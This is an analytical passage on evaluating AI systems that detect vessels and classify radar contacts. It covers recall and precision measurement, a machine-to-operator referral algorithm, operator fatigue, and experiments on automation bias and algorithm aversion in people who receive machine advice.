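Global Fishing Watch has since added optical images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, at a resolution of 10 metres. According to Global Fishing Watch's *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring*, this tripled its vessel detections. That is a large gain in coverage but not a threefold gain in recall, because the count also includes false alarms and repeat sightings of the same ship.

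### What a match with AIS can prove

Both services compare their detections with AIS, which developers can also use to estimate recall. They can take the ships that were broadcasting in the area an image covers, work out where each was when the satellite passed over, and count how many the software detected.

Measuring precision this way is harder. Suppose the software marks 1,000 objects and 600 match a broadcasting ship. The other 400, which a fisheries agency cares about most, might all be ships that weren't broadcasting or all be rocks, so precision could be anything from 60% to 100%.

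Some matches between detections and AIS messages are wrong. A ship travelling at 10 knots may be 3 kilometres from the position it reported ten minutes earlier. Software can estimate its new position from its course and speed, but in a busy strait several objects may lie close to the estimate. The software may then match a passing ferry's AIS message to a rock that was detected as a ship, and count the false alarm as a success.

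Recall measured on broadcasting ships probably also overstates recall on silent ones, which tend to be smaller. Suppose a detector finds 90% of 50-metre vessels and 70% of 25-metre vessels. If four-fifths of the broadcasting ships are 50 metres long and the rest are 25, its measured recall will be 86%. If those proportions are reversed among silent ships, it will find 74% of them.

A second sensor can help measure how many vessels radar software misses, including those that don't broadcast their positions. If optical images of an anchorage show 200 vessels and the radar software marks 160 of them, its recall is about 80%. This comparison works only if the ships stay put between the two images, and it overstates recall if both sensors tend to miss the same small boats.

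### Why the true error rate stays unknown

In daily use, people check what the machine flags and have little reason to look at the rest. An agency can therefore estimate precision from its ordinary work, but it also has to search unflagged images to estimate recall.

Estimating how many targets the software misses requires checking many unflagged images. Suppose software flags 1,000 of 10,000 images and analysts confirm 80 targets. They then examine 300 of the 9,000 unflagged images and find no targets. At 95% confidence, up to about 1% of the unflagged images could still contain a target, which would mean 90 missed targets. Recall could be anywhere from 47% to 100%. To show that the software missed no more than about ten targets, the analysts would have to examine about 2,700 unflagged images and find no targets, which is nearly a third of the work that the software was supposed to save.

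The answer treated as correct may be only another person's opinion. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's first labellers, volunteers from the armed services, were inconsistent, and that some wrote expletives on the images. Commercial firms replaced them with mixed results, and the geospatial agency now has a labelling contract worth about $700 million.

Independent confirmation of a classification usually requires someone to go and look. A patrol boat can check whether a flagged vessel is a trawler if it is still there, but a crew that finds empty water cannot tell a false alarm from a ship that has moved on. After an air strike, investigators may be unable to inspect the wreckage on the ground. In both cases the agency learns only about the contacts it chose to act on, which are probably the ones that looked most convincing.

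Armed forces also have reasons to keep their results secret. An opponent who knew that a model fails in snow, or on ships under a certain length, would know how to hide from it. But secrecy prevents outsiders from telling a system that works from one that nobody has tested properly. A military could keep the results classified and still disclose how it ran a test, how many objects were in it and who decided the correct answers.

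## An experiment on dividing radar contacts between machine and operator

A machine can refer its doubtful contacts to a person, but a person with too many contacts runs out of time or makes mistakes. Kaza and colleagues developed a method for deciding how many contacts a machine should refer, and which ones. They tested it on volunteers who sorted simulated radar contacts into hostile and non-hostile. Each volunteer and the machine together incurred a lower penalty for mistakes when the machine used this method than when it referred contacts at random. The machine in the test was a fixed decision tree, not a trained network, but the method works with any classifier that gives a probability for each contact.

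### The referral index

The referral index of a contact is the expected cost if the machine classifies it, minus the expected cost if the operator does. Let $p$ be the machine's probability that the contact is hostile and $w$ the number of contacts it refers in one batch. At that load the operator has a recall of $T_w$ and a false-positive rate of $F_w$. If correct answers cost nothing, the index is

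$$R(p,w)=\min\{p\,c_{fn},\;(1-p)\,c_{fp}\}-\left[(1-p)\,F_w\,c_{fp}+p\,(1-T_w)\,c_{fn}\right]$$

The first term is the lower of the penalties for the machine's possible answers. The terms in brackets are the operator's expected false alarms and misses. The full version also subtracts a fixed penalty per referral, which the experiment set at zero.

The experiment used a penalty of 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a miss. An operator who followed the instructions perfectly would have a recall of 87% and a false-positive rate of 4.6%. The index for two contacts, one at 50% and one at 5%, is as follows.

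| | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Machine answers "hostile" | 0.5 × 8 = 4.00 | 0.95 × 8 = 7.60 |
| Machine answers "non-hostile" | 0.5 × 12 = 6.00 | 0.05 × 12 = 0.60 |
| Machine's cost (the lower of the two) | 4.00 | 0.60 |
| Operator's false alarms | 0.5 × 0.046 × 8 = 0.18 | 0.95 × 0.046 × 8 = 0.35 |
| Operator's misses | 0.5 × 0.13 × 12 = 0.78 | 0.05 × 0.13 × 12 = 0.08 |
| Operator's cost | 0.96 | 0.43 |
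| Referral index | 3.04 | 0.17 |

Referral saves about 3.0 on the first contact and about 0.17 on the second, so the first contact, which is the doubtful one, is referred first. The second contact would not be worth referring if there were even a small penalty for the operator's time, such as the 0.5 per referral in one of the paper's illustrations.

The index peaks at 40%, the decision threshold for these error penalties, where the machine's two answers are equally bad. It is negative below about 3% and above about 83%. Above 83%, it is better for the machine to call the contact hostile itself, because the operator would wrongly clear 13% of hostile contacts.

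That would be alarming if the label led straight to a missile launch, since the contacts most confidently labelled hostile would get no human check. But a launch decision would use different penalties for error. With the 99 and 1 from the earlier example about using force, the machine would refer contacts it rated between about 84% and 99.9% likely to be hostile, and treat everything below that range as non-hostile. The penalties therefore determine which contacts a person sees, and a commander who sets them carelessly could remove the human check where it matters most.

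### Choosing how many contacts to refer

For a fixed load, the best choice is to refer the contacts with the highest indices. The team's total expected loss is the expected loss if the machine classified the whole batch, minus the sum of the indices of the referred contacts. Only that sum depends on which contacts the machine refers.

The algorithm then tries every allowed load $w$. For each one, it calculates all the indices using the operator's error rates at that load, selects the $w$ contacts with the highest indices and adds those indices up. It keeps the load with the largest total. With 30 contacts and loads from 6 to 15, it ranks the contacts ten times instead of searching through more than 600 million possible selections.

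The algorithm's only input about the operator is how the two error rates change with load. Kaza and colleagues found that a simple model predicted the measured rates to within ten percentage points. In the model, an operator takes 12 seconds per contact and so finishes ten in a two-minute round. Any contacts beyond ten get a random label.

This example uses an invented batch of 30 contacts, with five at each of six probabilities: 2%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. The operator's rates come from the 12-second model.

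| Contacts referred | Operator's recall | Operator's false-positive rate | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 87% | 4.6% | 17.0 |
| 10 | 87% | 4.6% | 24.1 |
| 12 | 81% | 12% | 16.8 |
| 15 | 75% | 20% | 5.8 |

The expected cost is 46.2 if the machine classifies every contact, and referring ten to the operator cuts it by more than half. Referring 15 loses most of that gain, because the operator no longer reaches every doubtful contact and the extra five were better left to the machine.

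The order of the contacts can also change with the load. At a load of ten, a contact at 80% ranks above one at 5%, but at a load of 15 it ranks below. The algorithm therefore recalculates the indices for each load instead of ranking the contacts once.

### What the volunteers did

For the first experiment, Kaza and colleagues recruited 28 adults through public advertisements and paid them 25 Canadian dollars each. The volunteers clicked dots on a simulated radar screen to see each contact's speed, altitude, origin, weapons, electronic emissions and reply to an identification query, then used a printed decision tree to classify it. People in preliminary trials had taken 9 to 15 seconds per contact, which allows 8 to 13 contacts in two minutes, so the researchers considered loads of 6 to 15 contacts per two-minute round. After three practice rounds, each volunteer did 24 rounds, six at each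 of four loads (6, 9, 12 and 15). The researchers interpolated the error rates for the loads between these four. They used data from 18 of the 28 volunteers.

The second experiment had 15 new volunteers, 14 of whom were included in the analysis. This time a machine processed batches of 30 contacts using a simpler decision tree, which had a recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 18%. The researchers prepared 12 batches and used each one twice, once with the index policy and once with a policy that referred contacts to the operator at random. The random policy referred seven contacts per batch, the best number for random referral given the error rates from the first experiment. The index policy rarely referred more than nine. Over 12 batches, the totals were 84 contacts under the random policy and 70 to 100 under the index policy, so the operators' workloads were similar.

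The index policy had the lower average cost, with a paired t-statistic of 25.61 and a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻¹². With 14 participants, that means the average gap between the policies was nearly seven times its standard deviation across participants. The statistic measures how consistent the gap was, not how large. The paper plots each participant's costs but does not state the average saving, or how many hostile contacts the index policy caught. In the invented batch above, referring the top seven contacts would save 18.8, compared with 4.7 for seven chosen at random.

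Part of the consistency comes from the design. In most rounds the machine classified more than 20 of the 30 contacts, and its answers did not depend on the operator. If everyone saw the same 12 batches, as the description suggests, the machine's mistakes on the contacts it kept were also much the same for everyone. The test is therefore good evidence that other volunteers would show the same gap on these batches, but it doesn't measure how much the gap would vary with other traffic.

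Kaza and colleagues also ran what they call a worst-case test, which gave a t-statistic of 4.99. They say they added a standard deviation to the cost of random referral and subtracted one from the cost of the index policy. That widens the gap in favour of the index policy, so either their description reverses the signs or the test isn't a worst case. The main result does not depend on this test.

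### A weak rival and a convenient task

Random referral is a weak baseline, since few designers would ignore the machine's uncertainty when deciding which contacts to refer. A stronger baseline is to always refer a fixed number of contacts but choose them by their index. Kaza and colleagues compared this policy with the other two only in simulation, using 25 sets of costs and error rates and 2,000 batches for each. The full algorithm cost at least 15% less than random referral every time, but only slightly less than the fixed-load policy. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing the right contacts rather than adjusting the load. An agency could keep its operators' load steady, which the researchers suggest may also be less stressful.

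The volunteers were not military operators. Someone with years of practice might need 8 seconds per contact instead of 12 and get through 15 in a round, so the best load would be higher. An experienced operator might also notice things that no decision tree includes. But the method doesn't depend on the volunteers' error rates, and an agency can measure those of its own operators in 24 rounds, which take 48 minutes per person.

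The researchers dropped anyone who completed less than 55% of the contacts. In the first experiment, that meant fewer than about six contacts per round, or more than 20 seconds per contact. Some of the ten people dropped may not have been trying, but others may just have been slow, and a ship's captain can't exclude slow operators. The measured rates therefore probably overstate what an average person can do at high loads. They are also averages over 18 people, so a load that suits the group could be too high for some members.

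Contacts that a volunteer did not reach got a random label, a rule that Kaza and colleagues say they chose for convenience. This rule accounts for much of the fall in accuracy. In the 12-second model, the operator is as accurate on the tenth contact as on the first, and the rates fall only because nobody looks at the rest. The table shows the model's results at a load of 15 under three rules for the five contacts that the operator doesn't reach.

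| Label for unreached contacts | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random, as in the experiment | 75% | 20% |
| The machine's own answer | 85% | 9% |
| Non-hostile | 58% | 3% |

Keeping the machine's answer looks like by far the best option, though the second row is somewhat too favourable. It uses the machine's average error rates, but the machine does worse than average on the contacts it refers to the operator. Treating unreached contacts as non-hostile makes the operator miss 42% of the hostile ones. Designers could easily make this choice by accident, for example by leaving a contact's symbol unchanged until somebody clicks on it. The rule matters less for the second experiment, where loads mostly stayed below ten.

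More seriously, the method assumes that operators are as accurate on doubtful contacts as on others. This was reasonable in the experiment, because the researchers chose contacts of similar difficulty for the operator and built the machine's tree by merging branches of the operator's tree, so the operator always had information that the machine lacked. With a real radar, a contact may be doubtful because it is distant and its track is poor, which makes it doubtful for the operator too. If the operator's recall on such a contact were 60% and the false-positive rate 30%, referral at $p = 0.5$ would save 0.4 instead of 3.0. The machine would still put the contact near the top of the list, ahead of others where the operator could help more.

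Kaza and colleagues also assumed that the operator did not see the machine's probability and did not take into account that a referred contact is doubtful. They justify this by the short time available. Many real systems would show the machine's answer, which could raise or lower the operator's error rates.

The machine's probabilities also have to be right. In this experiment, the researchers calculated them from how often hostile and harmless contacts reached each end point of the machine's tree. A trained network may be overconfident. If it gives a score of 0.95 to contacts of which only half are hostile, the index is −1.1, and the network labels them all hostile without referring them to the operator.

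### Is it the number of contacts or the time?

An experiment with simulated ships suggests that the deadline matters as well as the number of contacts per minute, which is the only factor in the 12-second model. Palada, Neal and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the causes of adapting, and failing to adapt, to time pressure*, had people classify several ships at once, varying the number of ships and the deadline. The participants played a drone pilot watching ships cross a noisy camera picture, and a ship was a target if it had enough of certain features. *Prospective memory in the red zone* (Strickland, Elliott and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results. With five ships on the screen, people adapted by deciding on less evidence about each one, and failed to answer only slightly more often. When they had just six seconds for the whole group, their accuracy on target ships fell to about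 chance whether there were two, three or four ships, even though two ships leave twice as much time for each as four do.

The errors also went in one direction. People in a hurry still recognised non-targets correctly but missed targets, probably because they had no time to find all the features that make a ship a target. Random labels produce false alarms as well as misses. In air defence, an operator overloaded in this way would keep clearing airliners correctly but overlook the attacker.

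Strickland and colleagues then used a less severe version, with three ships in nine seconds, and also told participants to respond differently to any ship with both a lifeboat and a flag. Watching for these ships took attention away from the main classification task. Operators at sea have similar standing instructions, such as reporting certain vessels inside a temporary safety zone, so they are busier than the number of contacts referred to them would suggest.

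More contacts don't always lower accuracy if people can take longer. In *The Influence of Set Size in a Dynamic Decision-Making Task* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2024), 35 people online tried to find the one hostile ship among three, six or nine. The hostile ship either closed in on the participant's own ship or copied its movements. Participants moved their ship one step at a time, up to 35 steps, and watched how the others responded. Accuracy above chance did not differ significantly between the three group sizes, but people took 15.3 steps on average with three ships and 19.8 with nine.

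This is weak reassurance, because participants were right only 53% of the time overall, and Patton and colleagues suggest that even three ships may have been too many to keep in mind. Participants also stopped well short of the 35 steps, although those who took more steps tended to be more accurate. None of the participants had naval experience, and picking out one hostile ship in a group is a different task from labelling every contact.

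Adding a display to help operators can increase their workload. In a simulated air defence of a ship, *Supporting dynamic change detection* compared people with and without an added display for noticing changes. Those with the display reported a higher workload and let hostile aircraft hit the ship more often (p = 0.008), while the accuracy of their classifications did not differ significantly. Operators must also monitor a list of referred contacts, so a trial of a referral system should count hits or lost time as well as correct labels.

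### Fatigue over a watch

Kaza and colleagues let participants rest between rounds so that fatigue would not affect the results. A real watch lasts hours, and an algorithm that chooses the best load for each two-minute round does not account for how that load affects the operator later.

A follow-up, *Fatigue and task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification* (Seraj, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025), simulates ten successive batches of 20 contacts and an operator with four levels of fatigue. Each level lowers the operator's recall by 8.7 percentage points and raises the false-positive rate by 10 points. A moderately tired operator who is referred up to five contacts per batch has a 30% chance of recovering by one level. An operator who is referred more than ten does not recover, and no operator recovers from the highest level.

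In a sample run that began with a rested operator, the original algorithm referred so many contacts that the operator reached the highest fatigue level and stayed there. An algorithm that looked ahead referred fewer, which avoided this. Over 1,000 runs, the two algorithms had about the same average penalty at first, and the gap grew as the watch went on. With the look-ahead algorithm, the number of serious mistakes rose slightly for the machine but fell sharply for the operator. Seraj and colleagues chose the fatigue probabilities as an example, so the size of the gap means little.

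Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, tried a similar idea on collections of photographs and medical images. Their simulated experts improve as they warm up and then tire. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% and declines towards 70%. The method was more accurate than earlier ones that assume constant human performance, when the machine handled the same share of cases. But the method was designed for the same pattern of fatigue that the simulated experts follow. Before using either method to set the load, a navy would need to measure how its own operators' accuracy changes over a watch.

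## Experiments on when people accept a machine's identification

In the referral experiment, operators never saw the machine's own answer. People who do see it can make two opposite errors. Automation bias means following the machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because it gave no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting its advice when it is right. Experiments have found both, sometimes in the same people. In the experiment closest to military practice, West Point cadets followed wrong advice about aircraft less than half as often as civilians did. Other experiments suggest that people follow more wrong advice when they are in a hurry or see the advice before forming their own view. None of these experiments tested serving operators on a real system.

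### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants compared a picture of the aircraft with a guide to three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, then ten test rounds. In the first five test rounds they had 10 seconds and could see at least part of every feature. In the last five they had 7 seconds and one feature was completely hidden.

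After each answer, a supposed team member recommended an identification, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the recommendation was right. These combinations made eight kinds of advice. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answers.

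Participants got 53% of the practice rounds right on average, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. They changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the team member was well tested, they switched most often for the human analyst, but when it was still in training, they switched more often for the AI.

In the best-known result, Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched more often after AI advice if they had some AI background than if they had none or a lot. They scored each participant's background from 0 to 1, combining how much the person had heard about AI, their experience of programming and AI applications, and two quiz questions. Only 25 people got both questions right. In the fitted model, the switching rate was 20% for people with no background, 25% for people with some, and 16% at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger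 effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

The rise is better supported than the fall. The published coefficients give 16% only at a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9, where the curve gives roughly 19%. It is also unclear how much knowledge counts as "a little", because the raw averages peak near the typical score of about 0.2, while the fitted curve peaks at 0.42, above the scores of at least three-quarters of participants.

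Switching also doesn't always indicate over-reliance, because about half the advice in this experiment was right, and someone who switches after right advice has used the machine well. For people who had done badly in practice, a supplementary analysis counts only the switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. About 50% of these switches were improvements among people with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. This is more direct evidence that knowledge of AI helps people tell good advice from bad.

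### Cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main analysis uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could check the advice against the picture.

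| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice, if that was half | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| The same share, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

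The paper gives two rates for how often cadets followed wrong advice, 3.9% and 8.3%. The 3.9% is 20 out of all 516 rounds, including those where the advice was right. The 8.3% comes from a model that uses only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Dividing 20 by only the half of rounds with wrong advice gives 7.8%, so the change of denominator explains nearly all the difference. The 8.3% figure is the better measure of how often wrong advice misleads a cadet.

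The 44% and 45% for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. If half the advice was right, the cadets received right advice in about 258 rounds and "rejected" it in 229 of them, or 89%, which is too many for all of them to be real refusals. The study defines following advice as switching to it, so the 229 probably include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. Cadets had got 77% of their practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so more of their first answers would have needed no correction. The cadets may therefore have made fewer real refusals than the civilians, even though the two percentages are nearly equal. For the same reason, the paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups does not show that people refuse needed corrections more often than they accept harmful changes.

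Cadets also paid more attention to what the researchers told them about testing. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when told it was still in training, while the civilians' rate was almost the same in both cases. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but it could not help the cadets here because the researchers had made both advisers equally accurate.

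Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the cadets' better results. Their own model gives little support for the role of AI training, since a participant's AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice after controlling for being a cadet. The groups also differed in many other ways. The cadets were all at one American academy and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited took part, and more conscientious cadets may have been more likely to volunteer.

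The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the task of matching a tail to a picture had not changed, but they accept that changes in people's experience of AI explain part of the cadets' higher AI scores. A new civilian sample from 2025 would have been a better comparison.

The stakes were low for everyone. Cadets received a small bonus in their course marks for finishing the survey, whatever they answered, and no lives depended on their answers. A real crew might check the machine's identification more carefully, or might accept it to avoid being blamed for overruling it.

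The experiment also left out one half of automation bias, which is missing a target because the machine gives no alert. The researchers could not measure how often this happens because participants always saw the aircraft. A search task would suit that better. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes one in which people use automatic cues to search real sonar scans of the seabed for realistic objects that the researchers have inserted. If the software left some objects unmarked, researchers could count how many of the unmarked objects people overlooked.

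The results also don't show why the 20 wrong switches happened. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people don't check easily available evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. A cadet who never looked at the tail again needs a prompt to look, but one who saw that the tail was wrong and still switched needs a reason to trust what they saw.

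### Time pressure and the order of advice

Everyone in the aircraft task gave an answer before seeing the advice, but on a real display the machine's label often appears first. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested both orders, with and without time pressure. Participants used a set of rules to choose among several medicines for a sick alien. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 0.70.

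A 60-second countdown for each puzzle created time pressure. It turned red at zero, but participants could keep working. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each, some with the timer and some without. The table shows over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that matched the participant's final answer.

| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
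|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

The timer raised over-reliance from 41% to 59% when the advice came first, but only from 36% to 44% when participants had to answer before seeing the advice. This fits anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it, stopping sooner when they are short of time.

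Yet the extra over-reliance barely reduced accuracy. Under the timer, the scores for the two orders did not differ significantly, and showing the advice first saved 14 seconds per puzzle. At those rates, a person completes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 22, and earns about 22 points instead of 17. Advice also helped more under the timer, because people working alone did much worse when hurried. Compared with working alone, seeing the advice first raised the score by 0.11 without the timer and by 0.23 with it.

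An agency sorting thousands of fishing boats might therefore show the machine's label first and accept some over-reliance. An air-defence crew would have more reason to take the 14 seconds, if it has time. Neither should rely on the exact figures, because the screen showed everything needed to solve each puzzle, while a radar contact often can't be identified from the screen alone.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off for the same 159 participants and found no significant rise in over-reliance when the advice came first. Participants who had worked against the timer kept hurrying after it disappeared. Operators might likewise keep hurrying when a quiet watch follows a busy one.

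Time pressure can reduce people's reliance on AI advice as well as increase it. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less, perhaps because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it. Whether time pressure leads to automation bias or algorithm aversion may therefore depend on which answer the person already has in mind when time runs short.

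People who over-relied on the advice in the first ten minutes also tended to do so in the second ten. Their responses to wrong advice could identify them, whereas personality questionnaires could not reliably do so in advance. Swaroop and colleagues then looked at a group who saw both orders of advice under the timer. On hard puzzles, answering before seeing the advice raised the over-reliers' score from about 0.55 to 0.70 but only slowed down the rest. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a navy could plant wrong advice in training exercises and have only the operators who follow it answer first.

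In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to surveillance. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets watched a landscape from a drone's viewpoint and had 2.5 seconds to say whether each object was a target. The aiming mark over the object was red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. One version of the AI was faster but less accurate than the other.

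When the advice was right, participants were right 87% of the time with the fast AI and 90% with the slow one. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50% and 61%. Because there were only two possible answers, 50% accuracy means that participants rejected about half of the fast AI's wrong advice. The paper's term for their response, "blind compliance", is therefore too strong, since someone who blindly followed wrong advice would be right 0% of the time.

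The comparison also changes speed and accuracy together, so it cannot isolate the effect of timing. Accuracy is not an obvious explanation for the gap, because greater trust in the more accurate AI would have made its rare mistakes more dangerous, and the result went the other way. To test timing alone, the experiment would need a fast and a slow AI with equal error rates.

Baker and colleagues also simulated teams by combining the answers of people who had worked alone. Teams of eight were right 74% of the time when the fast AI gave wrong advice and 100% of the time when the slow one did. If eight people answered independently and each was right 61% of the time, a simple majority vote would be right only about 73% of the time. The 100% is therefore due largely to how the simulation weighted answers by response time, or to which people and objects it combined. It is little evidence of how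 a real crew, whose members talk to each other, would handle a wrong label.

### Learning when the advice is reliable

A machine is rarely equally reliable on every contact, so an operator needs to know when to believe it as well as how often. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have built several tasks to study this. In one, described in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, 98 students looked at 96 simulated periscope images and judged each ship's type (warship or merchant) and heading. The automated advice they received was fully right on 100% of the images in clear weather, 50% in haze and 0% in fog, or 50% overall. It was right on 67% of the near ships and 33% of the far ones.

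If the advice was always right in clear images, always wrong in fog, and right on 67% of near ships, those figures together imply that in haze it was right on every near ship and wrong on every far one. A student who noticed this pattern could have known exactly when to follow the advice, which the 50% average alone would not have shown. The paper's title states its main conclusion, that meaningful communication from the software helped people match their trust to its reliability, while superficially humanlike features did not.

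The overall score also combines two separate judgments, type and heading. The software got the type wrong on 24 images and the heading wrong on 24 others, so its advice was fully right on only 50% of the images, although it got the type right on 75%. An operator who only needs to tell warships from merchant ships would trust the software too little if told the 50% figure.

The university's maritime classification task addresses a weakness of the aircraft experiment, in which distrust of the machine cannot be separated from confidence in one's own answer. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* describes experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which 260 students used rules to sort a highlighted contact on a sea chart into one of six types. They stated their confidence before seeing the machine's recommendation, then accepted or rejected it. A student who rejected the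 advice when only 50% confident probably didn't trust the machine, while one who was 95% confident may have trusted it and still kept their own answer.

Displaying the machine's confidence seems to be of limited help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from a recommender. Transparency made their use of the advice more accurate, but information about the automation's confidence did not. Choosing a vehicle differs from identifying a contact, but the result suggests that printing a score beside each ship may not help analysts much. By analogy, marking the part of the hull that led to the label "tanker" would give the analyst something to check, which a score of 0.87 would not.

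### How a better machine can make a team worse

Even an operator who knows the machine's error rate can misuse its advice by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the operator and the machine both classify a ship as a tanker because of its long, low hull. If the operator treats the machine's answer as an independent second opinion, the hull gets too much weight relative to other evidence, such as the ship's speed. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, call this correlation neglect and work out when it does harm.

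In their model, $\tau_H$ measures how much evidence the human has and $\tau_A$ how much the AI has. Either of them alone is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{\tau/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. Trust $\beta$ is the weight that the human gives the AI's evidence, with 1 meaning full weight. If the human ignores the overlap, the team's accuracy is

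$$\Phi\left(\frac{\tau_H+\beta\tau_A}{\sqrt{2\left(\tau_H+\beta^2\tau_A+2\beta\lambda\tau_A\right)}}\right)$$

The numerator is the evidence for the right answer and the denominator is the noise. The last term, $2\beta\lambda\tau_A$, is the extra noise from counting shared evidence twice.

An operator with $\tau_H=2$ is right 84.1% of the time alone. The table gives the accuracy of this operator working with each of four machines, first at full trust and then at a trust of 0.285, the level Kong and colleagues measured in a separate dataset.

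| Machine alone | Overlap with the operator | Team, full trust | Team, trust of 0.285 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | none | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| 59% | 90% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| 70% | 90% | 83.1% | 84.1% |
| 81% | 90% | 84.1% | 84.4% |

When 90% of the machine's evidence repeats what the operator already knows and the operator trusts the machine fully, replacing a machine that is right 59% of the time with one that is right 70% of the time lowers the team's accuracy from 83.7% to 83.1%. The better machine has more evidence, but the operator counts the repeated part twice. The machine has to be right 81% of the time before the team matches the accuracy of the operator working alone.

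The fall is only just over half a percentage point, but the 70% machine with no overlap gives a team three points better than the 81% machine with 90% overlap, because everything the less accurate machine contributes is new. A buyer who compares only the machines' own accuracy would choose the wrong one. This is the same problem as with the two networks described earlier that misclassify the same rocks, except that a person replaces one of the networks.

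Kong and colleagues used data from 315 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two language models released in 2024. Help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, and the study did not observe a better machine lowering a team's accuracy. The estimated overlap between a person's evidence and the model's was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out people ignoring this overlap completely. An analyst and a classifier looking at the same radar image would probably share much more evidence, but nobody has measured how much.

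The data showed that people trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The team with GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, while GPT-4o alone would have been right 88% of the time. In the table, the same low trust removes the harm done by a redundant machine but loses about half the benefit of an independent one.

### Reducing one error without raising the other

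Some measures only change how willing people are to switch to the machine's answer, so they reduce one type of error and increase the other. Measures that help people tell right advice from wrong can reduce both. Suppose there are two classes, and an operator who classifies 80% of contacts correctly works with a machine that classifies 95% correctly. If the operator's errors are independent of the machine's, they would disagree on 230 of 1,000 contacts, and the machine would be right on 190 of those. On another 10, both would be wrong, and nobody would notice because they agree.

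| What the operator does when the machine disagrees | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts half of its advice | 95 | 20 | 125 |
| Accepts 80%, after encouragement to trust it | 38 | 32 | 80 |
| Accepts 20%, after a warning about automation bias | 152 | 8 | 170 |
| Accepts 90% of the right advice and 10% of the wrong | 19 | 4 | 33 |

The warning leads the operator to follow less wrong advice, but total mistakes rise from 125 to 170. Encouragement has the opposite effect. Only the operator in the last row does better than the machine alone, which would make 50 mistakes. If the machine were right only 60% of the time, the warning would cut mistakes from 300 to 240, while encouragement would raise them to 360. Judging a training course on automation bias therefore requires knowing how accurate the machine is.

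Kong and colleagues found something similar when they simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's using only the person's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule accepted the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, while real people accepted it in 70%. The rule would have raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With the weaker Llama, it would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, apparently because people could read the AI's reasoning and spot some of its mistakes, whereas the rule could not.

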